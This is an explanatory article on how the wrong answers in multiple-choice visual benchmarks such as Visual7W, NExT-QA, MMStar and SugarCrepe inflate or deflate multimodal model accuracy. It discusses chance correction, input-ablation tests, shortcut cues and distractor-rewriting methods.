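# How the wrong answers in four-option visual benchmarks change the accuracy that multimodal models score

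## What a four-option question measures

A multimodal model takes images or video as well as text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Many of these benchmarks are multiple-choice. An item is one benchmark question with its image or video and its answer choices. The correct option is the choice marked right in the answer key, and the wrong choices are distractors. A four-option item has one correct option and three distractors. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the correct option.

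*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a 1914 school reading test in Kansas and attributes its later popularity to automatic marking. Benchmark designers favour it for much the same reason. A program can compare one letter with the key at almost no cost and get the same result on every run. Free-text answers need a judge, usually another language model, and *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the judge's version moved scores on one benchmark by 6%. But multiple-choice questions need someone to write the wrong answers, and those answers determine what each question tests.

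### One photograph, two sets of wrong answers

In a hypothetical item, the photograph shows a beagle on a porch beside a food bowl, and the question is "What is next to the food bowl?" Two writers supply different sets of wrong answers.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| A | a bus | a foxhound |
| B | a beagle (correct) | a beagle (correct) |
| C | a tractor | a basset hound |
| D | a bicycle | a bloodhound |

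To answer the easy version, a model only has to tell an animal from a vehicle, which it could do from a blurred thumbnail. For the hard version, it has to examine the ears, legs and coat. A foxhound looks much like a beagle but is larger, so the model may also have to judge the dog's size against the bowl. With the same photographs and questions, a model could score 95% on a thousand easy items and 40% on a thousand hard ones, and both scores would be accurate because they measure different distinctions.

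The dogs in the second set are hard negatives, meaning distractors that closely resemble the correct option by design. When the options are whole sentences, a hard negative often keeps the correct option's wording and structure but changes one detail, such as "a beagle to the right of the bowl" instead of "a beagle to the left of the bowl". The distractor must still be wrong. If the photograph showed only the dog's head, "a foxhound" could arguably be right too. The distractor would then be invalid, and marking a model wrong for choosing it would not measure the model's visual ability.

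Neither version tests whether a model could have named the breed unprompted. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak et al., 2025) describes multiple choice as a test of discrimination, meaning whether the model can tell the correct answer from the particular wrong ones offered. Producing an answer without options is a different and usually harder task.

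### Chance level and the correction for it

The chance level is the accuracy expected from uniform random guessing: 25% with four options, 50% with two, and 10% with ten. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) lowers it further by having several questions share one pool of options. When three ten-option questions pool their thirty options, a random guesser gets all three right about four times in 100,000.

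Because chance levels differ, raw accuracies from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The usual remedy is the chance-corrected score,

s = (a − g) / (1 − g),

where a is the accuracy and g the chance level. A model with 70% accuracy on four-option items gets (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60, or 60%. The same 70% on two-option items comes to only 40%. Random guessing gives zero on average, and a model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts whose items vary in their number of options, applies the formula item by item.

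The formula follows from the assumption that a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses evenly among all the options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives the formula above. If the assumption holds, the corrected score equals the share of items the model knows.

Educational testers have long used a version that counts wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives it as R − W/(C − 1), with R items right, W wrong and C options per item. For 70 right and 30 wrong out of 100 four-option items, this gives 70 − 30/3 = 60, the same result. Frary notes that when nobody skips an item, the correction only rescales the plain score. It therefore cannot change the order of two models on one test with a fixed number of options.

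### Elimination

The weak point is the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible" for human examinees, and it is hardly more plausible for models. Much of a test-taker's knowledge is partial. On the hard beagle item, a model might rule out the bloodhound because the ears are too short, but be unable to distinguish among the other three options. It then guesses among them and is right 33% of the time. If it can also rule out the basset hound, it guesses between two and is right 50% of the time.

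Frary gives the example of an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one distractor on each and guesses among the rest. This examinee should get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. If the examinee could rule out two distractors on every item, accuracy would be 50% and the corrected score would be 33%.

The same arithmetic shows how little a single accuracy figure settles. Each row below describes a model that scores 70% on four-option items.

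| Distractors ruled out on the items it does not know | Success rate when it guesses | Share of items it knows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25% | 60% |
| one | 33% | 55% |
| two | 50% | 40% |

Whether elimination should count in a model's favour depends on whether the model uses the image. A model needs the image to reject a bloodhound by its ears, but it can reject a bus without the image because buses do not stand beside food bowls. Both kinds of elimination count equally towards accuracy and the corrected score.

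Numerical options can also let a model get credit after a wrong calculation. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), a text-only study, models worked on the same calculation problems with and without listed answers. When a model's answer was far off without the options, it often computed the same wrong value with them and then picked the nearest one. In some responses, the model stated that its computed value was not among the options.

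An attractive distractor can also push accuracy below chance. A model that firmly takes beagles for foxhounds will score 0% on beagle pictures that offer "a foxhound" as an option, while a model that knows nothing and guesses will average 25%. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that, under several scoring methods, misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance. A low corrected score may therefore reflect a mix of ignorance and confident mistakes.

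### Withholding the image, the question or the options

A more direct way to find out what an item requires is to take something away and run the benchmark again.

| The model receives | It does not receive | What accuracy above chance means |
|---|---|---|
| question and options | image (the blind test) | the items do not all require the picture |
| image and options | question (the no-question test) | the picture and the options give the answer away, or the options do so alone |
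| options only | image and question | something about the options marks out the correct one, or the model remembers it |
| image only, with an instruction to reply with a letter | question and options | the answer key favours certain letters, and so does the model |
| image and question | options | the chance level is close to zero, so the model must have produced the answer itself |

The most common test is the blind test, in which a model answers the questions without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% text-only accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which uses college-level exam questions with figures. Random guessing on four options gives 25%, so many of these questions can be answered without their pictures. The blind score measures only what a model can do without the picture. When the picture is present, the model may well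 use it, even on questions it could answer without it.

The no-question test detects a different fault. Both versions of the beagle item fail it because only one of the four options is in the photograph, so a model that recognises beagles can choose it without knowing the question. To make the question necessary, the writer would have to use distractors that are also in the photograph, such as the chair and the boots on the other side of the porch. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish vision-language benchmark, includes both this test and the blind test.

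Researchers use "no question" for two different procedures. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, hide the options along with the question, so the model sees only a video and a request for a letter. This measures position bias, a model's tendency to favour certain letters or places in the list, against an uneven answer key.

Some audits flag an item as soon as one model answers it correctly without the image. This is weak evidence that the item does not need its image, because if five models guess at random on four-option items, at least one of them will be correct on about 76% of the items. For multiple-choice items, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses averages instead of such counts, including the average accuracy that models gain when they receive the image. The gain ranged from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical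 exam questions, to 0.773 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The gain near zero on MedXpertQA-MM may mean that the items do not need their images or that the models could not read them.

### Shortcuts, knowledge and memory

Accuracy above chance in a blind test has at least three possible causes, and Piercy and colleagues point out that the score alone does not separate them. All three could explain a correct answer to the easy beagle item. "A beagle" is the only animal in the list, so a model can pick it as the odd one out. General knowledge that dogs eat from bowls on porches leads to the same choice. If the item and its key were in the model's training data, the model may remember the answer.

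The odd-one-out cue is a shortcut, a regularity that identifies the correct option without the ability the item is meant to test. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes an extreme case as a control. Models had to work out a volume from images and choose from five options listed in order of size, with the correct value always third. On average, accuracy was 39 percentage points higher than with free-form answers to the same questions. Gemma4-31B rose from 35% to 78%, and it reached 100% without any images because it chose the third option every time.

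Shortcuts are usually less obvious than that. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and it reached high accuracy on several popular text benchmarks. The options must therefore contain patterns that help identify the correct answer, but because they trained the model for this task, the result doesn't show how much an ordinary model relies on those patterns.

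Ordinary knowledge may be worth rewarding in a benchmark of general competence, but it is a problem in one presented as a test of vision. The hard beagle set removes most of the advantage from such knowledge, because any dog may stand beside a bowl. A guesser who knows that beagles are a more common pet than bloodhounds still has a slight advantage. The effect of memory is harder to remove. New distractors would remove the odd-one-out cue, but a model that remembers "a beagle" as the answer would still choose it. Only a new photograph with a different answer would expose the memorization.

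*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to separate some of these causes in text benchmarks. One example lists a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only these options may choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the question must be about recycling, which is closer to answering the real item. *BenchMarker* therefore asks three models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It counts a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question does not match the original. To find memorised items, it searches the web for copies. The language model used as judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the shortcut decisions and, with a search engine, on 71% of the decisions about copies. This agreement is high enough to be useful for auditing a whole benchmark,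 but rather low for judging a single item.

### What educational testing knows about distractors

Exam writers consider a distractor, or wrong option, effective if it attracts test-takers who lack the knowledge being tested but not those who have it. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, set two conditions for this: at least 5% of examinees choose the distractor, and weak examinees choose it more often than strong ones. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) notes that the 5% guideline does not apply to items that more than 90% of examinees get right, because too few examinees answer incorrectly for every distractor to reach 5%.

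Item discrimination measures how well a whole item separates strong from weak test-takers. One common index is the share of the top 27% of test-takers who answer correctly minus the share of the bottom 27% who do. If 80% of the top group and 30% of the bottom group answer correctly, the index is 0.50. An item that everybody gets right has an index of zero.

By these standards, many distractors do not work. Tarrant and colleagues examined 514 four-option items from nursing exams in Hong Kong and found that 52.2% of the distractors worked. Only 13.8% of the items had three working distractors, and 12.3% had none. The average item had about one and a half, so a student often had a real choice between only two or three of the four options. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* reports a similar result for 737 five-option items, in which 68% of the distractors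 were each chosen by fewer than 5% of candidates.

This is why research on the number of options tends to recommend fewer. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of studies, quoted in Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018), Michael Rodriguez recommends three options, "one correct option and two plausible distractors". Adding more did little to improve the test statistics and usually produced implausible distractors, while shorter questions leave time to ask more of them. Tarrant and colleagues cite a review in which going from four options to three made questions easier by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

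The advice applies only partly to AI benchmarks. A model does not run short of exam time, and a third distractor lowers the expected accuracy of blind guessing from 33% to 25%. But if the third distractor is a bus and the other three options are dogs, a model that rules out the bus still has a 33% chance of guessing correctly.

Applying item statistics from exams to benchmarks is riskier. In *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026) found that items with more working distractors discriminated better, with a correlation of 0.53 over 691 items. But they had a median of only 33 users per item, and when they split the users into random halves and computed the discrimination index in each, the two sets of values correlated at just 0.15. A benchmark run on thirty models has about as many test-takers per item, and models trained on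 overlapping data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

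## Visual7W and NExT-QA: the same questions with different wrong answers

In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) kept the photographs, questions and correct options of Visual7W and replaced the wrong answers. Their model's accuracy on four-option items rose from 65.7% to 84.1% with one set of replacements and fell to 57.6% with another. They also ran the model without the photograph, without the question and without either, and these results show why the accuracy changed.

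### Distractors written without the photograph

To build the Visual7W benchmark, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) paid online workers to write questions and answers about 47,300 everyday photographs. Workers then wrote three wrong answers to each question. They saw the question and the correct answer but not the photograph, and were told to write answers that differed in meaning from the correct one. Zhu and colleagues preferred this to automatic methods, which tended to produce paraphrases of the correct answer.

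Workers who write wrong answers without seeing the photograph can't know what else is in it. Chao and colleagues give the example of a question about which animal is running, where the correct option is "dog". Workers are likely to supply wrong answers such as "tiger", "lion" and "cat". These all suit the question, but only the dog is in the photograph, so a model can choose the correct option without reading the question, as in the beagle items.

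Zhu and colleagues had some evidence that their items were sound. Groups of five workers, deciding by majority vote, answered 96.6% correctly with the photographs and only 35.3% without them. But a neural network they had trained on the benchmark's training items scored 46.2% without the photographs. Their explanation was that the network had learned which answers were common, while the workers had no such training.

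Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, removed the question as well. Their network takes one candidate answer at a time, along with any other input, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It then chooses the candidate with the highest estimate. A version given only the answers scored 52.9%, more than twice the 25% expected by chance and slightly above the 52.1% they list for an earlier network that received both the photograph and the question.

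Jabri and colleagues also found that such skills did not transfer well between datasets. A version given the photograph and the answers scored 63.8% on Visual7W after training on Visual7W, but 29.4% after training on another dataset, VQA. Both datasets use the same collection of photographs, so Jabri and colleagues attributed the drop to differences between the datasets' answers.

Chao and colleagues repeated these tests with the same kind of network and added human results on 1,000 items, averaged over three workers per item.

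| The test-taker receives | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| options only | 52.9% | not tested |
| photograph and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| photograph, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |

The model scores only 3.3 points higher with the question than with just the photograph and the options. People gain 13.1 points from the question, but they still score 75.3% without it. When the photograph is missing, the model does far better than people because it has learned regularities from almost 70,000 training items. The human score of 88.4% is lower than the 96.6% in Zhu and colleagues' test, probably in part because that test used a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes.

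### A rule that only counts answers

A model can reach 52.9% from the options alone, and Chao and colleagues traced much of this to how often each answer appears as the correct option and as a distractor. In the training items, 19,503 different answers serve as the correct option, each about 3.6 times on average. If the roughly 210,000 distractors had been drawn evenly from those same answers, each answer would also have been a distractor about 10.7 times. The actual average was 7.2, so about a third of the distractors were answers that are never correct in the training items, and a model can learn to reject them whenever they appear.

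The researchers turned this imbalance into a rule that needs no neural network. For an answer that was correct c times and a distractor d times in the training items, the rule computes

c / (c + d/3)

and picks the option with the highest value. The division by three allows for the three distractors in every item, so an answer with no bias either way gets 0.5. An answer that never appears in training also gets 0.5. With the average figures above, the value is 3.6 / (3.6 + 2.4) = 0.6, and an answer that has only ever been a distractor gets zero. This rule picked the correct option on 48.73% of the test items, not far short of the network's 52.9%.

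### Three rules for better distractors

From these results, Chao and colleagues derived three rules.

- **Neutrality:** the distractors should be as likely as the correct option to be the right answer elsewhere in the benchmark. A model then learns nothing from counting.
- **Not resolvable from the question alone:** the distractors should be as plausible as the correct option to someone who reads the question but cannot see the image.
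- **Not resolvable from the image alone:** the distractors should suit the image. Each should either appear in it or be the correct answer to some other question about it.

A single distractor can rarely follow both of the last two rules, because an answer that suits both the question and the image is usually correct. If the question asks which vehicle is in a photograph of a train, "a bus" suits only the question and "a platform" suits only the photograph. Questions about position more often allow a distractor that suits both. For "What is next to the food bowl?", a chair on the far side of the porch is in the photograph and suits the question, but is still wrong. Most Visual7W questions don't allow this, so the researchers settled for a mixture in which some distractors suit the question and others suit the image.

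The researchers produced both kinds of distractor automatically. For distractors from similar questions, a program represented each question as the average of numerical vectors for its words, ranked the other questions by how close their vectors were, and collected their correct answers in that order. For distractors from the same image, it collected the correct answers to other questions about that photograph, in random order. Both methods reuse correct answers, which helps with neutrality. When a method found fewer than three distractors, the researchers added random ones from the original set.

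This procedure can easily produce invalid distractors, so the program applied two filters. It dropped any candidate that contained the correct answer or was contained in it, as with "daytime" and "during the daytime". It also dropped candidates too close in meaning to the correct answer, using a cut-off of 0.9 on a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of concepts. This filter was unreliable. "Lady" and "woman" score only 0.632, less than "cat" and "dog" at 0.857, so it would accept "lady" as a wrong answer where "woman" is correct.

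### Why the highest score shows no use of the photograph

The table gives the model's accuracy with each set of distractors. Every item has four options, so the chance level is 25% throughout.

| The model receives | Original distractors | Distractors from the same image | Distractors from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
| photograph and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% |
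| question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% |
| photograph, question and options | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% |

With same-image distractors, the model scores 84.1% whether or not it receives the photograph. Suppose the question about the porch is "What breed is the dog?" and the distractors "two", "in the morning" and "on the chair" are correct answers to other questions about the same photograph. Only "a beagle" is a breed, so a model can choose it without the photograph by matching the kind of answer to the kind of question.

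The highest accuracy in the table is therefore no evidence of visual grounding, which means basing an answer on what the image shows. The model may have used the photograph on some items, but doing so did not raise its overall accuracy. The chance-corrected score is still 79% and does not reveal the problem, because the correction adjusts for random guessing but does not adjust for shortcuts.

Distractors from similar questions give the lowest accuracy with all inputs, 57.6%, but better evidence that the model uses the photograph. Adding the photograph to the question and options raises accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 7.5 points for the original distractors. However, distractors from similar questions give little evidence that the model uses the question, since a model with only the photograph and options scores 55.0% and adding the question raises that by only 2.6 points.

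Chao and colleagues trained a separate model for each distractor set and each combination of inputs, so the 65.7% and the 84.1% belong to different models. Each model had tens of thousands of items from which to learn the regularities of its own set. The results therefore show what a model can learn to exploit. Benchmarks today more often test finished models, and these results don't measure how much such a model's score would change if someone swapped the distractors.

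### Combining the two kinds

The researchers put three distractors of each kind beside the correct option so that the model would need both the photograph and the question. With seven options, the chance level falls to 14.3%. The model scored 17.7% from the options alone, 23.6% when given the photograph as well, 37.8% when given the question instead, and 52.0% when given both. Removing either input now lowers accuracy by at least 14 points.

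The drop from 65.7% to 52.0% overstates the increase in difficulty, because random guessing is also less likely to succeed on the seven-option items. After correction for chance, the model's accuracy falls from 54% to 44%. Human accuracy falls from 88.4% to 84.1%, or from 85% to 81% after correction. Chao and colleagues attribute the human drop to the larger number of options. Invalid distractors, which they found in a few examples, could also explain some of it, but people can evidently still answer most of the items correctly.

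The seven-option result leaves open whether the kind of distractor matters or just the number. A further experiment in the paper separates the two by keeping the three original distractors and adding six more, chosen in a different way for each of three versions. Each version has ten options, so chance is 10%.

| Six additional distractors | Options only | Photograph and options | Question and options | Everything |
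|---|---|---|---|---|
| random, every answer equally likely | 39.6% | 53.4% | 52.3% | 61.5% |
| random, common answers more likely | 11.6% | 40.3% | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| three from the same image, three from similar questions | 15.6% | 22.2% | 31.9% | 45.1% |

When every answer is equally likely to become a distractor, rare answers appear as distractors as often as common ones. Common answers are correct much more often, so a model can still infer a lot about the correct answer from the options alone. Drawing common answers more often almost eliminates this problem, lowering the options-only score to 11.6%. But it hardly affects a model that also sees the question, which scores 50.3%, because a random answer seldom suits the question. Six random distractors lower the full score by about five points, compared with about twenty for six chosen ones.

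The method cannot make every question in VQA harder. Over a third of the validation questions have "yes" or "no" as the correct answer, and the only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no". Without these questions, the photograph added 17.3 points with similar-question distractors and 9.8 points with the original ones.

On COCO-QA, a dataset of automatically generated questions, a model that saw only the options scored 70.3% with same-image distractors, so the distractors were far from neutral. A likely cause is that COCO-QA has fewer than two questions per photograph, too few to supply most items with three distractors from the same image. The researchers filled the gaps with the ten most common answers, which a model could learn to treat as probable fillers. Reusing correct answers as distractors therefore does not guarantee neutrality, and a test on the options alone is still necessary.

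### NExT-QA and the missing question

*NExT-QA* (Xiao, Shang and colleagues, 2021), a later video benchmark, repeated one half of this method. It has five-option items about short videos of everyday life, many of them asking why something happened or what came next. To find distractors for each question, a program collected the answers to the 50 most similar questions of the same type. It removed answers that were nearly identical to the correct one or too unlike it to be tempting, then drew four from the rest. People then checked all the items and amended some options.

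This is close to Chao and colleagues' similar-question set, with better language software and a human check. The Visual7W results suggest that a model given the video and these options may not need the question. For example, one NExT-QA item asks what an adult does after a baby starts crawling away. The correct option is "follow the baby", and the distractors, which include "push the toy car" and "look into camera", come from questions about other videos. If the clip shows an adult moving after a baby and no toy car, a model can choose correctly without seeing the question.

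Xiao and colleagues tested several shortcuts in the text. For example, always choosing the longest option scored 21.0%, compared with 20% by chance. Some of these tests left out both the question and the video, but none gave a model the video and the options without the question.

In *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025) ran the no-question test on NExT-QA and five other image or video benchmarks. They used five small open models from 2024 and 2025, without any training on the benchmarks. The models averaged 61.11% with all inputs and 51.57% without the question. The researchers named this weakness easy-options bias, meaning that the distractors suit the picture so poorly that a model can find the correct option without the question.

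To test whether matching pictures to words could explain this, they used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and places images near texts that describe them. For each item, they chose the option closest to the image or video frames. CLIP never received the question and did no reasoning, but this method was right on 42.1% of the items. On average, then, the correct options describe the pictures better than the distractors do.

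As with the blind test, models that succeed without the question may still use it when they have it. Their success also doesn't always mean the item is flawed. If the options are "beach", "desert", "forest" and "city", a model can infer that the question is about the setting, but it still has to look at the picture to answer. Results on MMStar, an image benchmark with four options, fit this explanation for some items. On questions about the general content of an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the five models, scored 72.4% with the question and 64.8% without it. On science and technology questions, its score fell from 43.6% to 14.4%, well below chance.

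The NExT-QA results are harder to excuse in this way. On questions about causes, the same model scored 80.3% with the question and 62.6% without it. If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can explain events, the model should not be able to choose so many correct answers without being told which event to explain.

### Counting biased items

Zhang, Li and Fernando also counted the affected items. An item has easy-options bias if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without the question, and total easy-options bias if all five do. Among the benchmarks they counted, MMStar has the lowest share of items with easy-options bias, at 78.60%.

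That figure provides very little information, because five models guessing at random would reach the 76% already mentioned. On the five-option items in NExT-QA, random guessing by five models would reach 67%, so the observed share of 84.86% is more informative.

The stricter count is far more convincing. Five independent guessers would all be correct on about 0.1% of four-option items, which is one or two of MMStar's 1,500. The share that all five models answered correctly was 13.66%, or about 205 items. On NExT-QA it was 27.17%, where guessing would give 0.03%. Real models are not independent, and a shared preference for certain letters could raise these shares somewhat, but it is unlikely to raise them this much if the correct options are evenly spread over the letters.

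*Jako Tako or Fluent?*, which introduced the Polish benchmark mentioned earlier, describes a better way to select items for repair. While building the benchmark, its designers gave eleven models the image and the options without the question. They reviewed items that more than roughly 60% of the models, meaning at least seven, answered correctly. Eleven independent guessers would reach that threshold on a four-option item less than 1% of the time. Reviewers then replaced weak distractors, added options or turned the item into an open question.

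Even so, model answers are a rough guide to single items. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 3,000 items from three benchmarks by whether they could be answered from the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together. Labels taken directly from the models' successes and failures with inputs missing matched the human labels on 41.5% of the items, compared with 25% for random labels. A more elaborate statistical method reached 61.3%.

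### How GroundAttack replaces the distractors

Zhang, Li and Fernando built a set of programs called GroundAttack to repair the items. It keeps the picture, question and correct option, and uses three existing models in turn to write new wrong options.

The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes a detailed description of the image or of eight frames from the video. For an image, its instructions are to list at least six objects with their colours, sizes and textures, and to describe actions, positions and the overall scene.

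The language model DeepSeek-V3 writes 128 distractors from the description, the question and the correct option, without receiving the picture. Its instructions require each distractor to describe something that occurs in the picture and resemble the correct option, but answer the question incorrectly.

The selector then reduces the 128 candidates to four using SigLIP, a model that compares images and texts much as CLIP does. A clustering program sorts the candidates into four groups by wording, and the selector takes from each group the candidate that SigLIP rates closest to the picture. The grouping keeps an item from containing four versions of the same answer. Writing the distractors for both NExT-QA and MMStar cost less than nine dollars.

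The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. NExT-QA has five options before and after the change. MMStar goes from four options to five because GroundAttack supplies four distractors for each item.

| | NExT-QA, original | NExT-QA, new | MMStar, original | MMStar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance level | 20% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| with the question | 79.56% | 50.36% | 62.53% | 51.80% |
| without the question | 62.31% | 25.58% | 40.00% | 33.13% |

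When the model answers NExT-QA without the question, the new distractors remove most of its advantage over chance, leaving it within six points. Including the question now adds 25 points, up from 17. The other four models show the same pattern, and their scores without the question fall from 50–62% to 18–30%.

Most of this effect depends on the selector. When the researchers picked four of the 128 candidates at random, the model still scored 65.57% on NExT-QA when given the question. On MMStar, four of the five models scored slightly higher with random picks than with the original distractors, even though they had one more option to choose from. A language model told to write confusing distractors does not reliably do so.

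On MMStar the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the additional option lowers every score. The scores measured without the question are corrected for chance, which accounts for this.

| Model, without the question | MMStar, original | MMStar, new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23% | 16% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 29% | 14% |
| ViLA-3B | 19% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 23% | 2% |

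For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the new distractors removed only about a fifth of the advantage. Adding a fifth option also lowers the count of biased items. The share of MMStar items that at least one model answers correctly without the question fell from 78.60% to 67.86%, but if every model guessed at random, the fifth option alone would lower it from 76% to 67%.

Zhang, Li and Fernando conclude that the models now behave like random guessers, but for the stricter count this conclusion rests on an arithmetic error. After the change, all five models were right without the question on 3.20% of the items in each benchmark, and the paper gives 3.2% as the level expected from guessing. Five models guessing independently among five options would all be right on 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the items. The observed rate is a hundred times higher, although some of the excess could come from preferences the models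 share.

### Harder items or faulty ones

When given the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29 points lower on NExT-QA with the new distractors than with the original ones. The new items may be harder in the intended way, since the model can no longer pick the answer by finding the only option that suits the video. But some of the new distractors may be invalid, which would also lower the score, with or without the question.

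Only people who watch the videos can settle this, and Zhang, Li and Fernando acknowledge that they ran no human study. They relied on their own inspection of the distractors and on the fall in the models' scores. This is a serious gap because the method favours the kind of distractor most likely to be invalid. A language model writes the candidates without being able to check them against the picture, and the selector then picks those that describe the picture best.

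An example in the instructions to the distractor writer illustrates the danger. The question is what a white dog does after going to a cushion, and the correct option is "Smell the black dog". One of the sample distractors is "Walk towards the black dog", but the white dog may well have done that before smelling it.

A further doubt is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the descriptions and was also one of the models tested. If it mistakes a cushion for a pet bed, "pet bed" can become a distractor that it is especially likely to choose. This cannot explain the whole drop, because the other four models lost between 24 and 34 points on NExT-QA, about as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did.

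The selector could also have created a new shortcut. It picks distractors that closely match the picture, but the correct option was not chosen that way, so in some items it may now be the worst match. Without the question, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 18.41% on the new NExT-QA items, slightly below chance, as one would expect if it still picks the best match. Running CLIP on the new items and choosing the worst match each time would show whether the cue is strong enough to exploit.

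*Commonsense Video Question Answering through Video-Grounded Entailment Tree Reasoning* (2025) also rewrites NExT-QA, but to address a different fault, correct options that stand out even without the video. Four volunteers answered 1,000 original and 1,000 rewritten items. With the video, they scored 96.4% on the original items and 93.9% on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting can have spoiled only a small share of them. Without the video, their accuracy fell from 79.3% to 44.6% after the rewriting. GroundAttack's items have no comparable human score, so it is unclear how much of the 29-point drop comes from the model's weaknesses and how much from faulty distractors.

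## SugarCrepe: hard negatives that a text-only model can spot

Compositional tests measure whether a model understands how the parts of a sentence fit together. The model receives an image and two or more captions and must choose the one that describes the image. The wrong captions are hard negatives, which reuse most of the correct caption's words. For a photograph of a horse in a meadow, the captions might be "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so recognising the horse and the grass is not enough to choose between them.

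Researchers developed these tests mainly for models like CLIP, which choose the caption they rate closest to the image. In training, CLIP learns to match an image to its own caption among those of other images, and recognizing the objects is usually enough to do this. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption in two standard caption-matching datasets, and most models lost little accuracy.

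### Distractors made by editing captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then built a benchmark, ARO, in which word order matters. In one part, a program swaps two objects or two attributes, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". These items have two options, so chance is 50%. In another part, the program shuffles the correct caption in four ways, so there are five options and chance is 20%.

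*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces one object, attribute or relation at a time, for example "red apple" with "green apple". Its items also have two options. *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses replacements, swaps and negations, with several distractors per item. If a dog is white and furry but the annotations mention only "white", replacing "white" with "furry" produces another true caption. To avoid such invalid distractors, the program that generates them gives priority to opposites and words from related categories. In a sample, annotators still rated only about 70% of the swaps and negations as valid distractors.

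These programs also produced captions that no person would write. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from all three benchmarks. "The bush speaking in the garden", from VL-CheckList, makes no sense, and "There is a words", from CREPE, is ungrammatical. A reader can reject both without seeing the photograph.

### Two models that never see the image

To measure how often these cues alone identify the correct caption, Hsieh and colleagues used two text-only models. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other scores its grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored highest. The table compares them with the best of 17 CLIP models on each task.

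| Task | Plausibility model | Grammar model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replace | 43.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swap | 70.8% | 50.9% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negate | 66.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 59.8% | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, shuffled Flickr30k captions | 63.5% | 76.3% | 52.5% |
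| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

A text-only model outscores CLIP on nine of the ten tasks, and the plausibility model alone does so on all nine. The exception is object replacement in VL-CheckList, where CLIP only has to detect that an object is missing from the image.

This is partly because the CLIP models were weak. On ARO's relations, the best one was only four points above chance, so 61.7% was enough to beat it. Their low scores also suggest that they made little use of the cues in the text. The danger is greater for a model trained on similar distractors, because it can learn to recognise them and score well without getting better at reading images.

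### Rewriting, checking and balancing

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe in three stages as a replacement, using photographs and human-written captions from a large collection called COCO.

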